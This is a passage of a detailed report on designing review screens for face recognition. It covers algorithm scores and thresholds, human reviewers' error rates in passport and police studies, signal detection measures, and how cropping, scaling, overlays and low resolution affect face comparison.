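# Review screens for face recognition: presenting images so that people can catch the system's errors

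## What a reviewer of face matches has to decide

Face recognition software compares images of faces and scores how similar they are. Police forces use it to identify people in CCTV stills, border agencies use it to check that travellers own the passports they carry, and licensing offices use it to find people who hold two driving licences. In many of these uses, a person called the reviewer checks the software's result before anyone acts on it. The reviewer sees the probe image (the image of the person in question) on a screen with one or more photographs from a database, and has to decide whether any of them shows the same person.

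Adding a human reviewer does not by itself make face matching more accurate. The best algorithms have beaten untrained people at matching faces since about 2006, according to the FedID community's *Biometric Face Recognition* (2020), a primer for US policymakers. Review can still help because people and software fail on different images. Noyes and Hill, in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, point out that some pairs of photographs that defeat an algorithm are not especially hard for people, and vice versa. A reviewer improves accuracy by catching more of the software's errors than they add.

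### From probe image to candidate list

A face recognition algorithm has three parts (National Academies, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2024). A detector finds the face in the probe image and usually rotates, crops and shrinks it to a square, typically 112 to 256 pixels a side. A feature extractor, now a deep neural network, turns those pixels into a list of numbers called the template. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people so that templates of the same person are close together, despite changes in light, expression or head angle, and templates of different people are far apart. The comparator then measures the distance or angle between two templates and converts it to a similarity score, with higher scores for templates that are more alike.

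Each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores. Scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 are common, and one runs from 0 to 19,000. Scores are also distributed differently within each scale. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two images show the same person, and no single value indicates a strong match on every system. Operators sometimes assume that one does, and the National Academies warn that this can bias their review.

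To search a database, the system commonly compares the probe's template with every stored template and sorts the results by score. Two settings then control which candidates the reviewer sees. One is the number of top matches to return, and the other is a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. NPL (2025), the UK's National Physical Laboratory, describes both in its test of a police system. Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition algorithms, shows their effect in slides from September 2025. His example search returns eight candidates. The top three score 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626, and the last scores 0.016. A reviewer sees all eight if there is no threshold, but a threshold of 3.0 leaves only the first and removes the second, which falls short by 0.002.

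Raising the threshold reduces false matches (two people taken for one) but increases missed matches (one person taken for two). In an example from Noyes and Hill, an imperfect system set to accept 10% of different-person pairs rejects 13% of same-person pairs. When it is set to accept only 0.1% of different-person pairs, it rejects 53% of same-person pairs. Modern algorithms do far better on good photographs, but they have the same tradeoff.

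### Checking a pair, searching a list, confirming an alert

Passport gates produce the simplest review task. The gate compares a live picture of the traveller with the photograph on the passport chip, and if the similarity score is too low, an officer compares the two. Guidelines from Frontex, the European border agency, allow a gate to reject up to 5% of genuine travellers and accept up to 0.1% of impostors. Suppose 10,000 genuine travellers and 10 impostors pass through a gate that just meets both limits. The gate sends about 500 genuine travellers and practically all the impostors to the officer, so only about one in fifty of the people the officer checks is an impostor. The officer never sees an impostor whom the gate accepts.

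In police investigations, the reviewer gets a candidate list, the set of database photographs that one search returns, usually in order of score. The list may be long. The "Identify" system that South Wales Police used returned 200 candidates, as Noyes and Hill report from an evaluation by Davies, Innes and Dawson. Each wrong candidate is another chance for a false match. The National Academies calculate that a reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of different-person pairs has a 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%, chance of making at least one false match over 50 candidates. This calculation assumes that the 50 decisions are independent, which is hardly true when a reviewer can compare the candidates with one another, but it shows how the risk grows with the length of the list. British police also run such searches on the street, where an officer photographs someone with a mobile device and gets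 candidates back almost at once.

In a live alert, software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist and notifies an officer when it finds a match. The officer looks at the two images and decides whether to stop the person. The officer can then ask for a name and identity papers, evidence that someone working from stored photographs does not have. But almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist, so even a low error rate can produce more false matches than true ones. In South Wales's first live deployments, officers judged only 3% of the flagged faces to be true matches, though the share later rose to 46%. Both figures come from the officers' judgments, which nobody could verify.

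These uses also differ in how often a person has to look. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a large trial of search algorithms, investigations need human review every time. Access control and watchlists need it rarely, after a rejection or an alarm.

### What the system can miss

With good mugshots, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right person in 99.9% of searches for someone who was in a database of 12 million people. There are three kinds of remaining errors, and a review screen can help much more with some than with others.

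A reviewer may have to tell apart two people who look alike. In one trial that the National Academies describe, a database held a photograph of a woman among 12 million photographs of unrelated people. Every algorithm tested ranked her first in a search with her sister's photograph. A well-chosen threshold could have excluded her, but identical twins almost always score too high for that, and they account for about 0.4% of US births. Large databases also hold many unrelated people who look alike, and better algorithms are better at finding them. Noyes and Hill note that the newest algorithms may return several faces that closely resemble both the probe and each other.

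Here a screen can do most for the reviewer, because both faces are on it. The reviewer may also have information that the algorithm lacked. A template made from a square of 112 pixels carries no trace of fine skin detail, whereas a high-resolution photograph can show a mole or a scar that one twin has and the other has not. (Young twins often have no such marks yet.)

**Whether two unlike photographs show the same person.** A long gap in time, facial injury, blur, shadow or a turned head can lower the score for two pictures of one person. A low score can therefore mean either different people or a poor image, and a reviewer can't tell which from the score alone. NIST says algorithms "are not built to do exclusion". For at least 5% of images in its 2019 tests, the right person often came first but with a score so low that true matches could not be distinguished from false ones, and only a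 person could decide.

A screen can help only if it shows the relevant photograph. When the system rejects a traveller, the officer's screen shows the passport picture, and a good layout may help the officer see past ten years of ageing. When the system returns a list of candidates, the photograph appears only if it ranks within the cut-off. The National Academies give the example of a badly blurred probe image that NIST searched against 12 million faces. Two algorithms found the right person, one at rank 16 and the other at rank 42. A reviewer could have recognised that person in a list of 50 from either algorithm, but not in a list of ten.

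A reviewer has to consider whether the right person is in the database at all. Criminal investigators usually search without a threshold, so the system returns a full list of candidates whether or not the person in the probe image is enrolled. If the person is absent, every candidate is wrong, yet the list looks much like any other, and the top candidate may closely resemble the probe. Algorithms cannot yet report that a person is missing from the database without also losing some true matches.

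A screen can remind the reviewer that the person may not be among the candidates, and it can offer "none of these" as an ordinary answer. But a reviewer who correctly rejects all 50 candidates has learned only that the person is not among those 50. The right photograph may be at rank 51, in another database, or nowhere. No layout can show a person whom the search left out, so looking further requires another search, with a better probe image, a longer list or a different database.

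### Why strangers' faces are hard

People are good at recognising friends and relatives, even in bad photographs, in odd light or after a haircut. They are much worse with strangers, though most people think they are good with faces. *Identity in the spotlight* (Searston and Carragher, 2026) puts average accuracy on pairs of unfamiliar faces at between 60% and 90% in many tests, even with well-lit, front-facing pictures.

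One leading explanation is that familiarity consists of knowing how a particular face varies. Someone who has met a colleague hundreds of times has learned what stays constant in her face when she is tired, laughing, or under strip lighting, and can ignore the rest. A reviewer comparing photographs of unfamiliar faces cannot tell from experience whether a heavier jaw in one picture means that it shows another man or the same man through a different lens. An older explanation gives more weight to how people perceive a face as a whole, through the arrangement of its features. Researchers still argue about the two, and *Understanding face matching* observes that psychology has made comparatively little progress towards a theory of how people match unfamiliar faces.

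Experiments by Megreya and Burton suggest that matching strangers' faces and matching familiar faces are separate abilities. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* revisits their results, in which people who were good at matching strangers' faces were also good at matching strangers' faces upside down (correlations of 0.73 to 0.82), but their scores had little relation to how well they matched upright familiar faces. Megreya and Burton concluded that people match strangers' faces partly by matching the images, since the images are all they have. If so, how well a reviewer recognizes friends is a poor guide to how well they will match strangers on a screen, and the quality and presentation of the photographs matter a great deal.

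### Reviewers and facial examiners

A reviewer's work differs in time, method and training from that of the facial examiners who testify in court. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed standard from a US body for forensic science, divides comparison into three levels. Assessment is a quick look, often in real time and often without any record, as at a border. Review, typical of investigations, is more rigorous and may leave some documentation. Examination is the most rigorous and supports testimony in court. OSAC's *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2022), a draft, names a role for each level: the assessor, the reviewer who works through a system's candidate list, and the examiner. In everyday use, "reviewer" also covers assessors. Both check a system's results, often quickly and with little training.

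An examiner first decides whether the images are good enough to compare, then goes through the features of the face and weighs what they show. A second examiner should then check the conclusion. According to *Information sampling differences supporting superior face identity processing ability*, examiners rely more on this feature-by-feature comparison than typical viewers do. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues found that examiners chose the wrong person less often than other groups but missed the right one just as often, so their expertise may be mainly in spotting differences.

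This is a reason for designers of review screens to be cautious about borrowing from forensic practice. A procedure that works for a specialist with hours to spend and a colleague to check the result may be of little help to an officer with a queue of matches to review.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer can catch more false matches by telling faces apart better or by simply answering "different" more often. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, has a separate measure for each.

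Both start from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs to which the reviewer answers "same". The reviewer's false-match rate is the share of different-person pairs that get the same answer. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the point below which that proportion of the curve lies, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. Then:

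d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-match rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-match rate)) / 2

Sensitivity, d', is zero when a reviewer says "same" equally often to same-person and different-person pairs, and it rises as the difference between the two rates grows. Response bias, c, is zero for a reviewer who favours neither answer, positive for one who favours "different" and negative for one who favours "same".

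In an invented example, a system has reported 100 pairs of faces as matches. Of these, 50 show the same person and 50 show two people who look alike. Three reviewers each judge all 100 pairs.

| Reviewer | "Same" answers to the 50 same-person pairs | "Same" answers to the 50 lookalike pairs | False matches caught | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Ben | 42 | 8 | 42 | 1.99 | 0 |
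| Cleo | 25 | 1 | 49 | 2.05 | 1.03 |

Ada answers "different" every time, so she catches every false match but also overturns all 50 correct results. Her record would look perfect if her employer counted only the false matches she caught, but she is useless as a reviewer because her answers carry no information about the faces. (Because z(0) is infinite, her row uses a common correction that adds half a "same" answer to each count and one pair to each total.) Officers accepted 3% of South Wales's first live alerts, so someone like Ada would have agreed with them 97% of the time without ever finding anyone.

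Ben and Cleo are harder to compare from the raw counts. Cleo catches seven more false matches, but her sensitivity is almost the same as his. She is more reluctant to say "same", so she also misses 25 true matches, while he misses eight. A new screen that made Ben respond like Cleo would not have helped him tell faces apart any better. It might still suit an agency that fears a wrongful arrest more than a lost lead, but changing the instructions might have achieved as much.

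The formulas apply to decisions about single pairs. With a candidate list, a reviewer can also correctly answer "same" when the right person is on the screen but pick the wrong face. Counting that error as a hit would overstate the reviewer's accuracy, so a test with lists has to record which face the reviewer chose.

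## How often reviewers err on the faces a system returns

The Australian Passport Office uses face recognition to catch people who apply for a passport under a second name. The software searches the passport database with each new application photograph and returns a list of candidates, and an officer checks whether any of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports a test that recreated this task with real passport photographs. Students and passport officers both got about half of the lists wrong.

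### Eight candidates from a million passports

The researchers made each list by running a commercial algorithm over more than a million passport images and taking the eight strangers it ranked closest to the applicant. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring stranger with a photograph from the applicant's previous passport, which for adults was almost ten years older on average. They shuffled the eight positions so that the order gave no clue. The reviewer either picked a face or answered that the applicant was not there.

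In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists with no time limit. They were right on 45% of lists for applicants in their forties, 41% for applicants aged 14 to 22, and 39% for children, even though the two photographs of each child were only about six years apart. *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children* describes an earlier test in which practitioners also did worse on children, judging 74% of those pairs correctly compared with 92% of adult pairs.

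The students scored 45%. Picking at random from the nine possible answers would give 11%, so they were getting information from the faces. But someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without catching any frauds.

Errors were about as common on lists without the applicant as on lists with the applicant. When the applicant is absent, the only way to go wrong is to pick a stranger, so the students made a false match on something like half of those lists. People in other experiments are also quick to pick someone. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, all of them innocent, and 57% of participants in one task and 74% in another still identified one as the perpetrator. (Those candidates came with random criminal histories or random similarity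 scores, which swayed some of the choices.)

People do much better on single pairs, where *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average observer makes 10% to 30% errors. Even on lists of ten faces that researchers had assembled from photographs taken on the same day, people made about 30% errors. The Sydney researchers attribute part of the difference to ageing, which makes the applicant harder to recognise. Ageing can't explain the errors on lists that did not contain the applicant. They attribute those errors to the eight closest faces in a million passports being easier to mistake for the applicant than faces that a researcher picks from a small collection.

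The small size of the photographs may have made the task harder. Each was 213 by 268 pixels, less than 5 cm high on the 15-inch laptop display. The experiment did not test larger photographs, so it does not show how many errors a better layout could have prevented.

### Years in the job

In the second experiment, passport staff did the same task, with 180 lists each and 18 seconds per list. The 24 review staff were ordinary passport officers who had a little training and checked about 60 candidate lists a day. There were also seven facial examiners, whose job was to handle the cases of suspected fraud that review staff passed on. Some of the examiners also gave evidence in court. A comparison group of 48 students and members of the public had no training.

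The review staff got 48.1% of lists right and the untrained group 47.6%. The staff had been in the job for between two months and 26 years, but accuracy did not rise with length of service. Scores varied far more between individuals than between the two groups, with passport staff scoring anywhere from 20% to 85%.

The examiners got 69.1% right. Their error rate was 25 percentage points lower on lists without the applicant. On the other lists they found the applicant 18 points more often, because they picked fewer wrong faces. Response bias was close to zero in all three groups, so caution alone doesn't explain the examiners' advantage. They may have done better because people who are good at matching faces are more likely to stay in the job, though the office had no formal selection test. Examiners also discuss cases with colleagues and get feedback on their decisions, and either could have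 helped. With only seven examiners, the experiment could not separate these explanations.

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had reported much the same a year earlier, using simpler tasks at the Sydney Passport Office. Thirty officers compared students who came to their desks with photographs on a laptop. They rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones, even though the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had picked each impostor's photograph from a small, very varied group. When 27 officers judged pairs of photographs, they took longer than a group of students but were no more accurate overall. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard measure of face-matching ability, officers averaged 79% correct and the general population 81%.

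All but three of the officers in the 2014 tests had taken a short course in comparing faces part by part. Their scores suggest that such a course does not make staff more accurate than the public, although White and colleagues did not test anyone before and after it. Officers may learn little from practice because people who accept a false match seldom find out.

In both studies, cases that are rare in practice were common. The applicant was present on half of the lists in the candidate-list experiments, but by one estimate only 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day would see one fraudulent application about every seven working days. Laboratory studies of identity checks have found that people miss more impostors when impostors are rare. Officers would probably learn to answer "not there" more often, which would reduce false matches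 but let more frauds through.

### Why a better algorithm returns harder faces

In a benchmark of the time, with a database of 1.6 million mugshots, the algorithm that made the passport lists put the right person in its top eight in about 90% of searches. The best algorithms now find the right person far more often, but they also return different wrong faces for a reviewer to reject.

Larger databases and better algorithms both put closer lookalikes on the list. A good algorithm returns fewer people whom a reviewer can dismiss at a glance than a crude one does, so a larger share of its errors are hard for people too. Reviewers then catch a smaller share of the errors, even though they are no worse at matching faces.

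In *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse*, Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared people's accuracy on candidate lists from older algorithms and from newer ones based on deep learning. According to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), people given lists from the newer algorithms less often picked the right person when that person was on the list, and less often rejected the whole list when the person was not. A shift in response bias cannot explain both increases in error, because a greater readiness to pick someone would have produced more false matches but fewer overlooked faces.

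The passport experiments may show the same effect. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, accuracy was higher for non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than for Caucasian ones (48.1%), even though people usually match faces of their own ethnic group more accurately. The difference arose mainly because people mistook fewer non-Caucasian strangers for the applicant. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the algorithm had many more people to choose from when finding lookalikes for Caucasian applicants. The researchers had not planned this comparison and offer the explanation only as a possibility.

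Argueta and colleagues varied the size of the database in a test of eyewitness memory. Their 104 student participants learned a man's face from several photographs and, a minute later, looked at six mugshots one at a time. Most line-ups left the man out and included the stranger whom an algorithm had ranked closest to him in a collection of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. Participants picked this stranger in 8% of line-ups when he came from the smallest collection, 9% with the middle one and 20% with the largest. Those who picked someone were also more confident with the largest collection than with the middle one (6.2 against 5.4 on a ten-point scale).

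These percentages do not apply to review, because a reviewer has both faces on the screen and need not remember either. Part of the overall effect may also come from a change in the men used, because the researchers tested the largest collection only in a second phase, for which they replaced two of the six men. Participants who saw line-ups from the largest collection also picked the other wrong faces more often (42%, against 32% and 34%), although those faces did not depend on the size of the collection. That increase could be due to chance.

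### False matches at stricter thresholds

A system's false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly reports as matches at a given threshold. An agency can raise the threshold to lower the FMR, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The false matches that remain are the ones with the highest scores, and these should be the hardest for a reviewer to catch.

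For *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) used four commercial algorithms to compare photographs of about 2,000 people, then took different-person pairs from three intervals of similarity score. The intervals lie between the thresholds for false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, so a pair in the lowest interval passes the first threshold but fails the second. The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged twelve pairs from one algorithm, three from each interval and three that showed the same person, without being told what the algorithm had decided.

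Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest interval and 21% in the highest. They recognised 67% of the same-person pairs, with "I am not sure" counted as "different". Sensitivity follows from these rates:

Lowest interval: d' = z(0.67) − z(0.085) = 0.44 − (−1.37) = 1.81

Highest interval: d' = z(0.67) − z(0.21) = 0.44 − (−0.81) = 1.25

(The published value for the highest interval is 1.24, from unrounded rates.) The middle interval has a d' of 1.70, so most of the decline is between the middle and highest intervals. The short forms of the updated Glasgow test, whose pairs people helped to choose, give a d' between 1.64 and 1.75. A reviewer's score on such a test may therefore overstate how well they will do on faces that pass a strict threshold.

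Response bias (c) also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18. Edakoth and colleagues describe reviewers as less inclined to answer "different" in the highest interval, but a simpler explanation is that the faces in that interval look more alike. Reviewers saw the pairs in random order and did not know which interval a pair came from, so they cannot have adopted a different leaning for each. All three calculations also use the same hit rate of 67%, so a rise in the false-match rate lowers both d' and c.

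The researchers write in their discussion that detection "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting, but their results show a smaller fall, from about 91% of false matches caught to 79%. The share that reviewers missed more than doubled, from about 9% to 21%.

A stricter threshold can still be the safer choice because it leaves far fewer false matches to catch. Suppose a system makes 10 million different-person comparisons, as in one search of a database of 10 million people. It reports 10,000 false matches at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The difference, 9,000, is the number of false matches in the lowest interval. The same subtraction gives 900 for the middle interval and 90 for the highest.

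| Interval, by FMR | False matches in 10 million comparisons | Share that reviewers accept | False matches that pass review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 8.5% | 765 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 900 | about 10% | about 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 90 | 21% | about 19 |

(The 10% for the middle interval follows from its published d' and c.) Ten more false matches score above the highest interval, where the study had too few pairs to test reviewers. If reviewers accept between a fifth and all of those ten, just under 900 false matches get past both the system and the reviewer at a threshold set for 1 in 1,000. At a threshold set for 1 in 100,000, between 20 and 30 get past both, and the reviewer has to look at 100 false matches instead of 10,000.

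A stricter threshold causes more missed matches. The increase was small in this study, since each algorithm missed no more than 1% of same-person pairs at any of the thresholds. It would be larger with blurred or badly lit photographs.

Reviewers wrongly rejected a third of the same-person pairs, even though every same-person pair had scored higher than any different-person pair. At that rate they would overturn 330 of every 1,000 correct results. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers used only six same-person pairs and chose the lowest-scoring ones that still cleared the strictest threshold. Reviewers also saw three times as many different-person pairs as same-person pairs, which may have encouraged them to answer "different".

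The number of false matches that pass review is also uncertain. The estimates of 765 and 19 are probably too high for photographs of the same quality, because the different-person pairs came from near the top of each interval and the calculation treats every false match in the interval as equally hard to catch. Other features of the study tend to make the estimates too low. All the photographs were sharp, evenly lit and frontal, unlike many that police and border officers compare. Reviewers also decided without the system's result, and an officer who knows that the system has reported a match may be more likely to agree. The comparison between intervals is more reliable than the absolute numbers, but it also depends on few faces, since the 21% comes from nine different pairs.

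Passport officers with a candidate list were judging faces from the hard end of this scale. The eight closest strangers in a database of a million are roughly the eight that would pass a threshold set for an FMR of 8 in a million, so the whole list falls in the highest interval or above it. The same is true of a list of 50 from a database of 10 million. The comparison is rough because the algorithms and photographs differed, but it helps explain why people who do tolerably well on ordinary pairs do so badly on lists.

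### Equally accurate algorithms with different errors

The four algorithms that Edakoth and colleagues tested were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, some of which were easier for people to spot. The difference appeared mainly in the highest interval. The first two columns below are published values, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Algorithm | d' | c | False matches that reviewers accepted | Of 90 false matches, number that pass review |
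|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.31 | 0.32 | about 17% | 15 |
| B | 1.19 | 0.12 | about 24% | 21 |
| C | 1.06 | 0.02 | about 29% | 26 |
| D | 1.44 | 0.25 | about 17% | 15 |

An agency that compared these algorithms only on their own error rates would have little reason to prefer D to C. But almost twice as many false matches from this interval would get past a reviewer with C as with D. This may be because algorithms differ in how much they rely on the features that people use. A reviewer adds little to an algorithm that compares faces much as people do, because both will tend to confuse the same lookalikes. An algorithm that relies on other features may confuse two people whom a reviewer can easily tell apart. The study did not examine which features the algorithms used, so this explanation is a conjecture.

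Edakoth and colleagues recommend that agencies choosing an algorithm consider how well reviewers catch its errors. The idea is sensible, but the ranking in the table is a weak basis for a purchase because each algorithm was represented by only three different-person pairs per interval. One unusually convincing pair of lookalikes could move an algorithm from the top of the table to the bottom. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, and adding more reviewers would not correct this problem. The order also changes from one interval to the next. Algorithm A has the second-highest sensitivity in the lowest and highest intervals but the lowest in the middle one, where the differences between algorithms were no larger than chance would produce. A dependable ranking would need many more pairs from each algorithm.

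## Preparing and placing the two images

Reviewers rarely see a face exactly as the camera recorded it, because software may already have cropped, resized, compressed or brightened the probe image or the candidate image. Each of these changes can remove detail, or make two faces look more or less alike than they are. Researchers have tested some of the choices designers make here, and forensic guidelines cover a few others. Designers have to base the rest on how cameras and image files work.

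### Keeping the original file in view

The screen should load the original file from the camera or database, not a screenshot or a copy taken from a report. Office software often shrinks or recompresses pictures pasted into a document, and the loss becomes visible only when a reviewer zooms in. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which writes guidelines for people who compare faces, invited comments in 2023 on a draft about preserving image quality in desktop documents, according to Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*. NIST's list of facial comparison standards also includes guides to scanning photographs and to the effects of printing them. The recommendation to load the original file is based on forensic practice, not on an experiment.

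### Cropping, scaling and placing the faces

Both pictures should show the whole head, including the ears and hairline, with as little clothing and background as possible. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) points out that people comparing strangers rely heavily on hair, ears and the outline of the face. These features can reveal a difference when the eyes and mouth are unclear. Clothes are more likely to mislead. *Multiple-image arrays in face matching tasks with and without memory* (Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues) cites experiments in which people took a change of clothing or accessories as a sign of a different person. These findings make a head-only crop sensible, but they do not come from comparing different crops.

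The two heads should also be upright and the same size. OSAC asks practitioners to scale and rotate two images into alignment, using only tools that preserve shapes. Its guidance is for overlays, where one face lies on top of the other, so applying it to side-by-side images is an inference.

Software usually scales faces by the distance between the eyes, which is inaccurate when one head is turned. At 35 degrees from the camera, the eyes appear only about 82% as far apart as they do from the front (the cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82). Matching the eye distances would then make the turned face about 22% too large, and a reviewer might wrongly think the person has a long face. The height from the eye line to the chin is a better measure for a head turned sideways.

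An image's width and height must change by the same factor. Stretching a 4:3 video frame to fill a 16:9 panel makes every face in it a third wider, enough to make a narrow jaw look broad. OSAC also has a rule against tools that skew proportions.

Most face-matching experiments show the two pictures side by side, and review screens should do the same. The reviewer can then compare the two noses, for example, without having to remember either. The best experimental support for this layout comes from comparisons with wipes, described below. The ideal size and spacing of the pictures are still matters of judgement.

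With linked zoom and pan, moving or enlarging one picture does the same to the other. Only reasoning supports this feature: it keeps the reviewer from comparing an enlarged ear with a small one. The link should follow the parts of the face rather than positions in the file, so that zooming in on the left eye in one picture also zooms in on the left eye in the other. When the heads point in different directions, the software can't line up every feature at once, so the reviewer needs a button to turn the link off.

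Reviewers may also want to level a tilted head or brighten a dark face. Rotating a picture within its plane doesn't change the shape of the face. Brightening can bring out detail in shadow, but it can also turn pale skin pure white and erase a scar there. The software should apply every change to a copy, offer one button that restores the original, and record the settings in use when the reviewer answers, so that a colleague who checks the decision can see what the first reviewer saw. OSAC calls documentation best practice for feature-by-feature comparison, but the case for logging each adjustment is this report's own reasoning.

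### Overlays, wipes and blended images

Some comparison software can place one face over the other. In a blend, both faces are visible at once. In a wipe, a line moves across the screen, replacing the first face with the second. Both displays seem to be a stricter test than looking back and forth, because mismatched features should show up as a jump or a double edge.

Strathie and McNeill tested wipes in *Facial Wipes don't Wash* (2016). Wipes made participants less accurate than still pictures did in all three experiments, which used good photographs, disguised faces and degraded images. The same participants judged some pairs as wipes and others as still pictures, so differences between people could not explain the result. There was also evidence that wipes produced more false matches, the error that a review screen most needs to prevent. One possible reason is that the software has to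 align the eyes and mouths before the wipe starts, which removes some of the differences a reviewer could have noticed. The smooth change from one face to the other may also make them look like one person.

OSAC allows overlays only as an aid to feature-by-feature comparison, and only for sharp images taken from the same viewpoint. A CCTV still and a custody photograph will almost never meet these conditions. OSAC makes an exception for copies of one original photograph, as in forged identity documents, because their proportions are the same even if the quality is poor. Overlays work well here because the reviewer is checking whether the pictures, rather than the people, are the same.

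OSAC rules out measuring distances and angles on the two faces because research has shown that the results are inconsistent and can mislead. Some practitioners have drawn gridlines between the faces instead. *Expert facial comparison evidence*, which tests that technique, notes that earlier experiments had found many such mapping methods unreliable. A review screen should leave out rulers and gridlines, and it should not offer wipes or blends for ordinary comparisons.

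A more promising alternative lets the reviewer turn a face to see it from other angles. In four experiments summarised in HSToday, people compared a Facebook profile picture with either a still image or an interactive one. The interactive image improved accuracy for both ordinary participants and people with superior face recognition, even when the profile picture was pixelated. The researchers wrote the summary themselves. The method also needs more than the single frontal photograph that most databases hold. Views generated by software from one photograph would not be the same kind of evidence, because the software invents the missing side of the head.

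### How the camera and the years change a face

Two photographs of a face can be the same size on the screen and still be hard to compare, because the camera's distance changes the proportions of the face. A close camera enlarges the nearest features relative to the rest. If the ears are 12 cm farther away than the tip of the nose, a camera 32 cm from the nose draws the nose 0.44/0.32, or about 1.38, times as large relative to the ears as it really is. From 2.70 metres the ratio is 2.82/2.70, or about 1.04. *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* (2018) describes an experiment with these two distances. Changing the distance made people worse at matching unfamiliar faces, even though the pictures were the same size, but they matched familiar faces accurately at both distances.

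The camera's distance from the face causes this effect, although people often blame the lens. A wide-angle lens contributes mainly because people use it close up. Lenses can also bend straight lines, especially near the edge of the picture, so a face in the corner of a CCTV frame may be stretched.

Turning the head hides one side of the face and changes the outline of the nose and jaw. Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999), in *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, had people look for a face from high-quality video among photographs. Accuracy was poor, and worse when the viewpoint and expression differed. *View specific generalisation effects in face recognition* reports that front views and views turned to the side are better for comparison than views from above or below. This is a problem for police reviewers, because CCTV cameras are often above head height and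 most identity photographs are frontal.

Video compression saves space by discarding fine detail. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment by Keval and Sasse in which 80 untrained people compared good photographs with CCTV stills at four levels of compression. Accuracy fell by roughly 6% to 18% as video quality decreased. Participants said the eyes, nose and mouth were harder to see in the worst stills, particularly on darker skin, so they relied on hair and outline. Heavy compression can also leave small blocks and smears that a reviewer could mistake for marks on the skin.

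The face itself changes over time. OSAC's separate standard on the stability of facial features lists ageing, weight, health and substance use among the causes, and distinguishes passing changes, such as an expression, from permanent ones. A fuller cheek is weak evidence of a different person if the two pictures were taken eight years apart, but it would be much stronger evidence if they were taken on the same afternoon.

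The screen can state these conditions in a line under each picture: the date, the direction of the head, the height of the camera, the number of pixels between the eyes, and the distance, if known. Between the pictures it can give the gap in years. Software can measure much of this. The ISO standard for face image quality, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025), sets out measurements that a program can make separately for each image in a pair. Slides from the European Association for Biometrics (EAB, 2021) divide quality into parts such as head angle, motion, illumination and resolution. Naming the part that is poor is more useful to a reviewer than an overall score such as "quality 62", because a reviewer who reads "seen from above" has a reason to discount the apparent length of the chin. This argument rests on reasoning alone, so an agency that adds such notes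 should test whether its reviewers make better decisions with them.

### Why a larger picture holds no more detail

Software enlarges a small image of a face by calculating new pixels from the existing ones. Suppose a row of skin in a sharp photograph has the brightness values 90, 30, 60 and 60, where the 30 is a mole. A distant camera records only two pixels there, each the average of two values, so the row becomes 60 and 60. A second person with plain skin has the values 60, 60, 60 and 60, which also become 60 and 60. Enlarging either pair gives 60, 60, 60 and 60, so the mole is lost, and nothing in the small image shows which of the two people had it.

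The number of pixels covering a face falls with the square of the reduction in resolution. If a face has 100 pixels between the eyes in one photograph and 10 in another, each pixel in the second covers the same area of the face as 100 pixels in the first.

Enlarging a small face makes it easier to look at, but simple enlargement leaves visible squares whose edges distract from the face. *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* reports that people recognise low-resolution faces better after a filter has blurred them, which removes such edges. A screen should therefore enlarge smoothly. It should also state the magnification, for example "shown at 9 times original size", because a smooth, enlarged picture may look more informative than it is.

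### Accuracy with 5 to 30 pixels between the eyes

Merino and colleagues measured how much worse reviewers perform when faces are small. They took pairs of police mugshots with about 100 pixels between the eyes, shrank one picture in each pair until that distance was 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels, and then enlarged it to match the other. Each of the 100 untrained participants judged 320 pairs, 64 at each resolution. Half of the pairs showed the same person. The researchers used ArcFace, a face recognition algorithm, to select same-person pairs with low similarity scores and different-person pairs with high ones. Participants had 15 seconds to choose between "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" and "yes".

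| Pixels between the eyes | Same-person pairs correct | Different-person pairs correct | All pairs correct | Certainty | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
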